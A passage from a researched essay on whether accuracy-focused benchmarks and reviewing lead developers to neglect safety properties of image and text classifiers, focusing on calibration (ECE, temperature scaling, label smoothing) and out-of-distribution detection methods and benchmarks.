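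This counts mildly against the idea that reviewers are fixated on records. It is not decisive, because the reviews were written after Rolling Review began warning against the complaint, and reviewers who know the rule can word the same objection differently. For example, a request for one more experiment may really be a demand to beat one more rival. The passages were also hard to sort, and even after three rounds of work on the instructions, the two students' agreement was only 0.52 on the scale from chance to perfect. Oh's *Position* asserts that reviewers routinely ask for comparisons with the state of the art, but gives no count.

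### Papers that nobody submits

Reviewers may also prefer high scores without breaking any rule. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, a 2024 paper by Florian Karl and colleagues, argues that reviewers try to follow their instructions to assess novelty, significance and relevance, but because these are hard to judge, they use gains in accuracy, which are easy to see, as a substitute. Karl and colleagues disclose that conferences have rejected some of their papers for lacking competitive results. Their account is plausible and fits the complaints that authors made to ACL, but they did not test it.

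They also point out that researchers who fail to beat the state of the art may abandon the project because they expect a rejection. If so, any study of reviews would miss much of the effect. The team from the earlier example might try the safety method that lowers accuracy by 2 points, decide that no conference would take the result, and go back to tuning, so no reviewer would see the work. A study of submissions could then find no sign that reviewers favor high scores, even though fear of that preference had determined what people submitted. Researchers' beliefs about reviewers may matter as much as what reviewers do, and a survey could measure those beliefs.

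If reviewers reward high headline scores, the harm to safety research would depend on which score they look at. A paper on adversarial training can benefit by setting a record for robust accuracy. Authors who propose a general-purpose model with a built-in safety method are most at risk, because reviewers will compare its ordinary accuracy with that of models that have no such method.

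## What happened to calibration, which can be fixed without changing accuracy?

A team can remove most of a typical image classifier's calibration error without changing any of its answers, and the calculation takes less than a second. This makes calibration a good test of whether people neglect properties that a ranking doesn't measure. But because the fix is so easy, developers also have a defensible reason to leave it to whoever uses the model.

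### Measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, a researcher sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence, then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. ECE is the average gap, with fuller bins counting for more:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

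| Confidence range | Answers | Average confidence | Right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 60% | 11 (55%) | 5 points |
| 70–90% | 30 | 80% | 21 (70%) | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 50 | 96% | 43 (86%) | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 9%. The model is overconfident in every bin. It got 75 questions right, but its average confidence was 84%.

### A problem and its remedy in the same paper

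The modern literature begins with *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). Research from 2005 had found neural networks well calibrated on yes-or-no tasks, and Guo and colleagues were surprised to find that this no longer held. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, an old-fashioned five-layer network had an ECE of 4.85%, while a modern 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.53%. Most of the image and text classifiers they tested had an ECE between 4% and 10%.

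Part of their explanation is that a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce its training loss (the quantity that training minimises) by becoming more confident. In one run on CIFAR-100, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the network's probabilities were getting worse. A team that keeps the version with the lowest error will therefore keep an overconfident one.

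Guo and colleagues saw something similar with weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's internal numbers small. The best ImageNet models of 2015 used about a tenth as much of it as earlier models, and in their tests less weight decay meant worse calibration. They don't claim to have proved the cause of miscalibration, but their results show how choosing models by the headline metric could damage a property that the metric doesn't measure.

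The remedy they recommend is temperature scaling. A classifier first produces a raw score for each category, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before the conversion:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_k is the logit for category k and p_k is the resulting probability. Suppose three categories have logits of 4, 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the logits unchanged, the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At a temperature of 2, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Dividing every logit by the same positive number cannot change their order, so the top answer for each input stays the same, and so does accuracy. A temperature below 1 raises the top confidence, which helps a model that is not confident enough. At 0.5, the top confidence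 in this example would be 0.98.

To choose T, an engineer runs the model on labelled examples that it did not train on and picks the value that gives the right answers the highest probability overall (formally, the value that minimises their average negative log probability). The search takes about ten steps because T is a single number.

Temperature scaling cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% on CIFAR-100, and a 152-layer network's from 5.48% to 1.86% on ImageNet. It also worked on most of the text datasets, cutting a film-review classifier's ECE from 6.63% to 1.84%, for example. The exception was a set of Reuters news articles, where the ECE was already below 1% and rose slightly. More elaborate methods mostly did no better on images, and some changed the model's answers and made it less accurate.

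### How far temperature scaling spread

Specialists took up calibration. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, lists 82 ways to measure it and says that researchers have proposed about ten new ones a year since Guo and colleagues' paper. Some developers of large models measure calibration too. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) has an appendix on it, with a temperature fitted on a fifth of ImageNet's validation images. But nobody appears to have counted how many papers on other subjects calibrate their models.

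Software libraries were slower. The maintainers of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, accepted code for temperature scaling in August 2025, eight years after Guo and colleagues' paper, and the library added the method in *Version 1.8*. In *Temperature Scaling in Scikit-Learn*, virchan, a contributor who helped write the code, describes the library's rule of thumb for new methods: at least three years since publication, 200 citations, and wide use and usefulness. Supporters only had to show that temperature scaling was useful, which they did by testing it on neural networks and on XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees.

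This delay is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks. Many scikit-learn users work with models other than neural networks, and nobody had shown that temperature scaling helped them. The library also had a calibration tool with other methods. Users still have to turn calibration on themselves.

Training recipes for widely downloaded models are better evidence. PyTorch, a leading neural network library, offers ready-made image classifiers through its companion package TorchVision. PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision's Latest Primitives* (2021) explains how the team raised the accuracy of its standard ResNet-50 model from 76.1% to 80.9% in twelve steps, and gives the gain from each. The post includes no calibration step and reports no calibration metric, although its sample code prints the model's confidence as a percentage.

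In one of the twelve steps, after training was over, the team adjusted a single number, the size to which the program shrinks each photograph before passing it to the model. They chose the value on half of the validation images and checked it on the other half, where accuracy rose by 0.224 points. The team could have fitted a temperature in much the same way, using the same finished model and images. They were evidently willing to do this kind of work when it raised accuracy.

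Released models do seem to be uncalibrated. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) tested the most downloaded vision transformer in timm, another large collection of ready-made image models. (A vision transformer processes images with an architecture first designed for language.) As released, the model had an ECE of 9.42%. Temperature scaling reduced this to 2.59% and left accuracy unchanged at 85.14%. Several other popular timm models gave similar results.

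A broader study, *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023), tested 523 classifiers from TorchVision and timm and found that temperature scaling usually improved them. This also suggests that the developers had usually not fitted a good temperature themselves, because fitting another would then have gained little. In June 2026, *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* still treated low confidence in CLIP and SigLIP, two widely used image-and-text models, as something for the user to correct with a temperature.

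The evidence on text classifiers is thinner. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes classifiers based on BERT as moderately well calibrated straight after training. It presents temperature scaling as an extra step and supplies the code for practitioners to run themselves. (Chatbots raise a different problem, because they can also express doubt in words.)

Nobody appears to have counted how many released classifiers come with a fitted temperature, or how many products use one. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) calls temperature scaling the most widely deployed method for calibrating neural networks after training, but that could be true even if most products used no such method.

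### Methods that spread because they raised accuracy

Three other methods also affect calibration, but researchers adopted them for a different reason.

Label smoothing changes the target that a model trains towards. Instead of assigning probability 1 to the right category and 0 to the rest, it moves a small share α to all K categories equally:

new target = (1 − α) × old target + α / K

With label smoothing at α = 0.1 and 1,000 categories, the target is 0.9001 for the right category and 0.0001 for each of the others, so training no longer pushes the model towards complete certainty. Its inventors proposed it to improve ImageNet performance, and it reduced one model's error rate from 23.1% to 22.8%. Many of the best image classifiers then used it.

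Several years later, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, measured its effect on calibration and compared it with temperature scaling:

| Task | ECE with neither method | With label smoothing | With temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 15.0% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 7.1% | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| English–German translation | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.8% |

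Temperature scaling did slightly better on all three and required no retraining. But TorchVision's recipe uses label smoothing instead. It added 0.318 points of accuracy there, and PyTorch built it into its standard loss function.

Müller and colleagues remark in passing that calibration does not directly affect "the metric we care about (accuracy)" in image classification. It can affect the headline score in translation, where a search procedure uses the model's probabilities to choose the words. Raising the temperature improved the translation score a little, but less than label smoothing did.

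Comparing label smoothing with temperature scaling is close to a good test of the hypothesis, since they have similar effects on calibration but only label smoothing can raise accuracy. However, only the developer can apply label smoothing, because it happens during training, whereas anyone with some labelled data can add a temperature later. A developer who cared equally about both methods might therefore still include only label smoothing.

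Mixup, which has a similar history, blends pairs of training images and their labels, so a picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. It was already known for improving accuracy when *On Mixup Training*, by Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), examined its effect on calibration, which they called "hitherto untouched". They found better calibration on several image and text datasets. On ImageNet, mixup also gave about 0.4 points more accuracy than the alternatives they tried. The calibration benefit disappeared when they blended the images but not the labels, so it seems to come from the softer labels. However, *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports an argument that mixup does not necessarily improve calibration.

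An ensemble averages the predictions of several models. Practitioners had long used ensembles to win contests, including the Netflix prize. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), by Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, notes that ensembles of neural networks already improved predictions, and describes itself as the first study of whether they also estimate uncertainty well. They often do. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, found that ensembles improved calibration on both familiar and unfamiliar images, though they cite earlier studies in which an ensemble was no better calibrated than its members. Running several models costs several times as much as running one, so an ensemble can raise the score and still be too expensive for many products.

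In all three cases, the study of calibration came after accuracy, as the hypothesis predicts. This order does not show that people would have ignored these methods otherwise, and the motives overlap. In its post, the PyTorch team recommends label smoothing because it stops a model from becoming overconfident, which the team valued as a way to reduce overfitting.

### Better calibration as a by-product

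If nobody selects models for calibration, it should get better or worse as a side effect of whatever raises accuracy. Guo and colleagues found it getting worse, but four years later a team at Google found it improving.

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared 180 image models from 16 families. Two newer designs, vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, were more accurate and better calibrated than older networks, and they stayed better calibrated after the team applied temperature scaling to every model. More training data did not explain the difference. One model's ECE after temperature scaling stayed at about 1.85% when the team increased its pretraining images from 1.3 million to 300 million. The team suspected the architecture was responsible, and expected further gains in accuracy to keep benefiting calibration. If they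 were right, competition for accuracy would be improving calibration even if nobody rewarded calibration itself.

Later studies do not support this. Galil and colleagues found almost no correlation between accuracy and ECE across their 523 models. The correlation was often strong within a single family of models, but it was positive in some families and negative in others. Some vision transformers were the best calibrated models in the study, while others that were trained differently had unremarkable calibration.

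*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer designs with three older ones and found that the newer ones were more accurate but worse calibrated on ImageNet. ConvNeXt, one of the newer models, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4%, compared with 81.8% and 3.8% for an older vision transformer. The newer models were underconfident, unlike the overconfident models of 2017. After temperature scaling, ConvNeXt was better calibrated than the vision transformer, with an ECE of 1.6% compared with 2.1%.

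The methods that raise accuracy may be partly responsible. Label smoothing and mixup lower a model's confidence, and Thulasidasan and colleagues found that too much mixup makes a model underconfident. TorchVision's recipe combines both with CutMix, which also blends labels, and the team judged each method by accuracy. *ResNet strikes back* (2021), the training recipe for timm, also uses mixup and CutMix.

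In the PyTorch forum post *Significant Differences in the Confidence scores across IMAGENET1K_V1 and IMAGENET1K_V2 ResNet50*, a user reports that the old ResNet-50 gave its top answer for one photograph with 99.8% confidence, and the new, more accurate version with 58.4%. The user had expected the better model to be more confident and suspected a fault. One photograph isn't enough to tell which version is better calibrated, and Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the underconfidence they found. But such confusion is to be expected when a developer changes how confident a model is without saying so.

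Underconfidence is often the safer mistake. A hospital that sends every doubtful scan to a doctor would catch more errors, but doctors would have more scans to check by hand.

### Objections to expected calibration error

Calibration may also have stayed off leaderboards because researchers disagree about how to measure it. Expected calibration error (ECE) has several faults, and some would matter a great deal if it determined rankings.

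ECE depends on how researchers choose the bins. Suppose a bin contains ten answers with 72% confidence, nine of them right, and ten answers with 88% confidence, seven of them right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so the bin contributes no error. If the two groups are in separate bins, each bin has an 18-point gap between confidence and accuracy. Small test sets make the problem worse, because a bin with few answers can have a large gap by chance. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) proposed replacements for these reasons, but ECE is still the most common metric. Researchers also bin their data differently, so ECE figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

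ECE also measures calibration only for the model's top answer. A doctor may care more about whether a predicted 10% chance of cancer is accurate, even when the most likely diagnosis is harmless. Lane points out that calibrating the top answer does not guarantee that the other probabilities are right.

The most damaging objection is that a useless method can get an almost perfect score. A developer can measure a model's accuracy on some held-out images and then report that same figure as its confidence in every answer. Chidambaram and Ge did this with the popular vision transformer:

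| Version of the model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 85.14% | 9.42% | 0.227 |
| With temperature scaling | 85.14% | 2.59% | 0.220 |
| With the same confidence for every image | 85.14% | 0.18% | 0.275 |

The third version has by far the lowest ECE, but its confidence does not help identify which answers are wrong. The problem shows up in the Brier score, computed here over all 1,000 categories, which the trick raises (lower is better). Chidambaram and Ge found that many papers on calibration, including influential ones, report or emphasise only accuracy and ECE, the two numbers that still look good when the trick is used. They do not accuse any of these papers of using the trick.

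Galil and colleagues give an example of the opposite mistake. Model A predicts share prices with 95% accuracy and assigns 95% confidence to every prediction. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but assigns 60% confidence to its correct predictions and 40% to its wrong ones. Model A has an ECE of zero and Model B an ECE of 40%. Yet an investor who acted only on Model B's 60% predictions would never lose money. Model A's wrong predictions can't be filtered out this way because they have the same confidence as its correct ones.

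The Brier score isn't a complete answer either, because it combines calibration with the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model with a better Brier score may therefore be worse calibrated, according to scikit-learn's documentation. Model A also has the better Brier score.

A leaderboard that ranked models by ECE alone would therefore encourage the constant-confidence trick, and Haupt and colleagues' formula gives a reason to put less weight on any noisy measure. But a metric can become a headline metric without being good, as happened in the speech contests of the 1980s, which used one that ignored the meaning of words.

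### Neglect, or a job left for later?

Temperature scaling fits the prediction for a method that leaves the score unchanged. Specialists study it and libraries offer it as an option, but most of the released models that researchers have tested lack it. Byerly et al. note that Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark results, ranked ImageNet models by the share of images for which a model's first answer was right, so better calibration could not improve a model's place. Developers may have left temperature scaling out because it would not improve a model's rank, or because they did not need it.

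There is a good technical case for leaving calibration to users. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks, including mammograms, chest X-rays and satellite or wildlife images, and concluded that nobody needs to build calibration into training if they correct the confidence afterwards. The right temperature also depends on the data, so a hospital that retrains an ImageNet model on X-rays will need to fit a new one instead of using the developer's.

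Temperature scaling can worsen calibration when the inputs change. Hekler and colleagues fitted temperatures on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested the models on photographs with added blur, noise and other damage. For EVA, one of the newer models, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 1.8 points at the second-highest level of damage and 3.4 points at the highest. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling occasionally worsened calibration even on ordinary images. Many users, such as someone sorting holiday photographs, also need only the model's top answer.

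These arguments explain why a developer might not change a model's default confidence, but not why the developer would not measure it. TorchVision stores each model's accuracy, category names and image settings alongside the model, and could have stored its ECE and a suggested temperature there too. Users could have ignored them, just as they can ignore the recommended image size. That size also depends on the data, and users could have tuned it themselves, but the team tuned it for them because doing so gained 0.224 points.

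On this evidence, neglect seems the better explanation for TorchVision's recipe, whose stated aim was state-of-the-art accuracy. But it is only one recipe, and its developers may have pursued accuracy because users wanted it, not because of a leaderboard. Customers who ask only about accuracy would have the same effect as a ranking. Weather forecasting and medicine, where people act on the probabilities, are better places to look for the effect of demand.

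How much the omission matters depends on what users do after downloading a model, which nobody seems to have measured. Many users publish their code, so a researcher could sample public projects that act on the confidence of timm or TorchVision classifiers and count how many calibrate it first. If most do, users are reliably adding the step that developers left out. But if few do, many programs are acting on confidence figures that could be off by about nine points, even though a one-number correction would remove most of the error.

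## What happened to out-of-distribution detection, which accuracy does not measure?

A classifier trained on 1,000 categories assigns every picture to one of them, even a picture of something it has never seen. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives each input a familiarity score, and the system flags or refuses inputs that score below a threshold. As with temperature scaling, the hypothesis predicts that specialists will study detectors and most developers won't use them. But more accurate classifiers are often better at detecting unfamiliar inputs too, so competition on accuracy may have improved this safety property even where nobody adopted a safety method.

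### How to measure a detector

Papers usually report two metrics, one of which is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%. Suppose four familiar images score 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and four unfamiliar ones score 0.97, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40. The familiar image scores higher in 12 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%.

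AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a working system needs one. The false positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold lets through 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better. If 95 of 100 familiar images and 40 of 100 unfamiliar ones pass, the FPR95 is 40%.

Some papers swap the roles of familiar and unfamiliar images. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines FPR95 as the share of familiar images that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. AUROC is the same either way, but FPR95 figures from different papers may not be comparable. All FPR95 figures below use the first definition.

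### From the softmax baseline to the energy score

The simplest detector uses the model's confidence. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) took the probability of the model's top answer and treated a low value as a warning. The softmax function computes this probability from the model's logits.

The confidence scores were misleading on their own. A classifier for handwritten digits was 91% confident, on average, about random noise. But it was usually even more confident about real digits, so its scores separated the two with an AUROC of 90%. A CIFAR-10 model separated its own test images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%. The method did worse when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the familiar ones. For a program that labels parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC was 80% against tweets and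 61% against blog posts.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits a paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". It adds that earlier test data had often been poor or proprietary, and that Hendrycks and Gimpel avoided this problem by reusing existing datasets. They also invited other researchers to beat their baseline.

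One later challenger is the energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits and ignores their overall size, which also carries information about familiarity. The energy of an input x keeps it:

E(x) = −T × log Σ_i exp(z_i / T)

Here z_i is the logit for category i, and T is a temperature, normally 1. Training pushes energy down for inputs like the training data, so low energy suggests a familiar input. Researchers usually flip the sign so that a higher score means a more familiar input.

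Suppose one image gets logits of 4, 2 and 0 and another gets 2, 0 and −2. The gaps between the logits are the same, so the top probability is 0.87 for both, but the negative energy is 4.14 for the first and 2.14 for the second. Liu and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 model that was almost equally confident about a CIFAR-10 test image (1.0) and a photograph of a house number (0.99), but the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

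Across six sets of unfamiliar images, this model's average FPR95 fell from 51.0% with the softmax score to 33.0% with the energy score. The average AUROC rose by only one point, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on two of the six sets. Both metrics matter, because the softmax score's AUROC looks respectable even though it accepted about half of the unfamiliar images as familiar.

The program calculates both scores from logits that the classifier has already produced. It still picks the category with the highest logit, so its answers and accuracy stay the same.

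An out-of-distribution detector leaves accuracy unchanged if the system ignores its score, but can lower accuracy if the system uses the score to refuse images. Suppose a model would get 80 of 100 familiar images right, and the system refuses five of the 100, including two the model would have got right. If the benchmark counts a refusal as an error, accuracy drops to 78%. In the ImageNet contest, a refusal could never gain a point.

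### A field with its own benchmarks

Researchers built most of their tests by pairing existing datasets. In a common pair, a model learns the ten categories of CIFAR-10, such as aeroplanes and trucks, and has to flag pictures from SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. The two sets look so different that a detector may be reacting to style rather than unknown content. By 2022, detectors scored above 99% on some benchmarks, and Yang, Wang and colleagues complained in *OpenOOD* (2022) that some papers reported only the datasets on which their method did well.

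OpenOOD compared 35 methods from OOD detection and neighbouring fields under one protocol, but ran each only once. Post-hoc methods, which work on a finished model, generally did no worse than methods that need special training. Most methods did not affect ordinary accuracy.

Version 1.5 added larger ImageNet tests and a public leaderboard, and Zhang and colleagues repeated the smaller experiments three times. They also fixed a flaw in the first version, in which some categories that certain detectors saw during training turned up again among the supposedly unknown test images. The new version separates near-OOD images, which are hard to tell from familiar ones, from far-OOD images, which are easier. These are its AUROC figures for four post-hoc scores:

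| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability (2017) | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy (2020) | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Distance to similar training images (KNN, 2022) | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| Pruned internal activations (ASH, 2023) | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

No method was best on every benchmark. ASH, for example, ranked first on ImageNet but was one of the weaker methods on CIFAR-10. Detection on the far ImageNet images has improved a lot since 2017, but on the near ones, six years of work raised the AUROC of the same ResNet-50 by about two points. Some of this slow progress results from the benchmark's design, because Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet test sets into near and far according to how badly detectors did on them.

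All the post-hoc detectors left the ResNet-50's accuracy at 76.18%. Special training usually reduced accuracy by less than a point, though one method, MOS, reduced it by 3.4 points on ImageNet.

By 2023 there were hundreds of papers on OOD detection. This fits the prediction that specialists keep studying methods that leave the score unchanged. It also counts against the stronger hypothesis that leaderboards leave such topics with too few researchers. ImageNet's ranking did not measure OOD detection, and the specialists set up their own ranking.

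### Are better classifiers also better detectors?

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, questioned whether all this specialised work was necessary. In open-set recognition, which is nearly the same task as OOD detection, a model learns some categories of a dataset and then has to detect images from the others. On small image datasets, they found a correlation of 0.95 between a model's accuracy on the known categories and its AUROC for detecting unknown ones. Across a range of ImageNet models, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown categories that resembled the known ones and 0.63 for those that did not. *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* (2019) had already reported that the performance of detectors based on a model's outputs seemed to track the model's accuracy.

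Vaze and colleagues then tested whether improving the ordinary classifier would also improve detection. They trained it for longer, varied the training images more and added label smoothing, which are all techniques that image classification researchers had developed to raise accuracy. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories, the softmax baseline's AUROC rose from 57.7% in earlier work to 82.7%, above the 79.3% that the best specialised method had reached. When they gave one of the leading specialised methods the same training, it matched, on average, a simple baseline that used the top logit. Many of the gains that papers had credited to new detection methods could equally have come from better classifiers.

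This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the team changed the training and saw detection improve. It suggests that people who cared only about accuracy were also making models better at noticing the unfamiliar. (It also makes it harder to say how much of a rising safety score is due to safety research.)

Vaze and colleagues explain the link through calibration, reasoning that more accurate models should be better calibrated. That is doubtful, because accuracy and calibration were only weakly related in Galil and colleagues' study. Figures in *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) suggest a simpler reason. The softmax score separated unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified familiar ones with only 67.7%. A more accurate model produces fewer of these harder cases. If both AUROCs stayed fixed,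 raising accuracy from 76% to 81% would raise the overall AUROC from 85.2% to 86.3%.

Later work limits the finding, mostly for models that are already accurate. A second paper from Galil's team, *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023), reports correlations of 0.6 to 0.73 between accuracy and detection at most levels of difficulty. Among the most accurate fifth of models, the correlation was only 0.34 to 0.43. Some weakening is expected when models differ less in accuracy. But in that group, how well a model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones was a better guide to detection than accuracy was, and accuracy rankings leave that out too. Zhang and colleagues had expected two vision transformers with about 81% accuracy to beat a ResNet-50 with 76% at detection, but found no clear advantage. They suspected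 that the detectors suited older designs.

Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet models that shared the ResNet-50 architecture but were trained with different methods. Detection improved with accuracy up to 76.2%, the level reached by the original training recipe. Above that level it declined slightly, but the correlation was only −0.08, so on average detection stopped improving rather than clearly worsening. Many of the models below 76.2% had undergone adversarial training, so the rising part of the curve is partly a comparison between adversarial and other training.

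The average combines detectors that got much worse on the more accurate models, such as ReAct, with others that barely changed. Krumpl and colleagues found that training with mixup, CutMix or TorchVision's newer recipe brings a network's internal signals closer together, so the signals for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. TorchVision's developers chose that recipe for its accuracy, but several popular detectors work less well on the resulting model.

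Detection can also fall along with accuracy. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images for OOD research, describes an experiment that reduced the amount of training data in steps. Accuracy and detection declined together, most clearly for near- and far-OOD images and less clearly for images with little relation to the training data. The evidence consistently shows that making a weak classifier more accurate also improves its detection. For strong classifiers, the effect on detection depends on how the developer gained the accuracy.

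### The best results in 2025 and 2026

Data seems to matter more than accuracy itself. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested 44 downloadable ImageNet models on five sets of unfamiliar images. Their detector takes the network's internal description of an image, scales it to a standard length, and measures how far it lies from the centre of the nearest category. It allows for how widely images in a category normally spread. It had the lowest FPR95 of all the methods on 30 of the 44 models. Five of the models show what else changes the result:

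| Model | Accuracy | FPR95, softmax score | FPR95, Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 72.0% | 52.0% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 86.1% | 58.6% | 36.2% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L, extra training data | 88.2% | 35.0% | 18.8% |
| ViT-B/16, extra training data | 81.8% | 44.6% | 27.5% |
| EVA02-L, extra training data | 90.1% | 27.0% | 17.7% |

The most accurate model has the best result overall, 17.7%. Even the plain softmax score does far better on that model than the new detector does on the ResNet-50. But accuracy can't be the whole reason, because the ViT-B/16 is better at detection with either score than the ConvNeXt V2-L trained without extra data, despite being less accurate.

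The extra data came at least partly from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with thousands more categories. One of the five test sets takes its unknown categories from the same collection, so these models may have been trained on some of them. Vaze and colleagues raised the same problem about a transformer in their study. Overlap with that test set isn't the full explanation, because the extra data also reduced the ConvNeXt V2-L's softmax FPR95 from 63.8% to 38.7% on NINCO, a separate, hand-picked set.

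Developers gather more data mainly to make models more capable, so the resulting improvement in detection is still a by-product of the general race for capability. It differs from the by-product that Vaze and colleagues described, because a team can climb an accuracy ranking through training tricks alone and gain little in detection.

Some reported results are inflated. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, studied detectors that learn from examples of unfamiliar images. The usual test uses new images from the same unfamiliar dataset, so a detector can pass by learning to recognise that dataset. Lee and Kang also tested each detector on a dataset it had never seen. On ImageNet, the average AUROC of a simple linear detector dropped from 98.9% to 91.7%, compared with 89.1% for a score that had learned from no unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-100, it dropped from 94.5% to 74.7%,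 below the 80.8% of the score without such learning. Choosing a single setting on a separate validation dataset, as OpenOOD allows, did not inflate the results.

### Use in released models and products

OOD detection is well established in research papers, and the OpenOOD software makes dozens of methods available to specialists. It is harder to judge how often released models are optimised for it. Krumpl and colleagues tested 56 ResNet-50s, but they deliberately chose models that had not been optimised for OOD detection, so their sample is weak evidence of how common the practice is.

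A developer also doesn't need to add much to a classifier for users to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Any classifier that outputs logits or probabilities already provides the softmax score, and the user only has to pick a threshold. The right threshold, like the right temperature, depends on the user's data, and also on how serious a mistake would be. A developer could still publish an AUROC and a suggested threshold next to the accuracy figure.

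The evidence about deployed systems is mostly indirect. Müller and Hein write that practitioners most often use simple post-hoc detectors, because retraining large models is rarely feasible. Yang and colleagues describe training with outside examples of unfamiliar data as common in industry. Neither paper names a product. Krumpl and colleagues give two examples of why a detector would be useful, a self-driving car meeting an unexpected emergency scene and a food-sorting line where a foreign material could cause an allergic reaction, but neither example describes a detector in use. Their study does show some commercial interest, since the company Kestreleye funded it and two of its three authors are affiliated with the company.

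In medicine, researchers have applied distance-based detectors to scans and built dedicated benchmarks. One benchmark uses microscope images of human and canine tumours to test whether a detector flags unfamiliar types of tissue. This work shows adoption in research papers, but it doesn't show that any hospital's software rejects unsuitable images.

Companies may use OOD detection without publishing examples of it. A product team that sends every case below 60% confidence to a human reviewer is using Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, but may never call it OOD detection or write about it. A medical program that first checks whether a file is a chest X-ray is also detecting OOD inputs, by a different method. Searching for the technical term would miss both. Testing products from the outside would be more informative, for example by giving skin-diagnosis apps photographs of carpets and counting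 how many return a diagnosis. This would measure the behaviour whatever the developers call it, and wouldn't need their cooperation.

If such tests found that few products refuse unfamiliar inputs, leaderboards would be only one possible cause. Another is that current detectors raise many false alarms. Suppose a system uses the best detector from Müller and Hein's study on 10,000 images, 10 of which are unfamiliar. At the usual threshold, it would catch about 8 of the 10 but also flag about 500 familiar images, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would be right. A hospital might accept that if a missed case could be fatal, but many other users would switch the detector off.

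Ordinary variation in images makes false alarms worse. Zhang and colleagues added blurred, stylised and otherwise altered pictures of the known categories to the familiar ImageNet images. A good detector should accept these because they still belong to the known categories. The softmax score's AUROC against near-OOD images fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other detectors lost more than 10 points. MOS had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%, but it also lowers accuracy by 3.4 points. A developer who wanted the detector least affected by altered images would therefore have to give up some headline accuracy, even though OOD detection in general does not require it.

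## What happened to adversarial training in vision, where it lowers accuracy?

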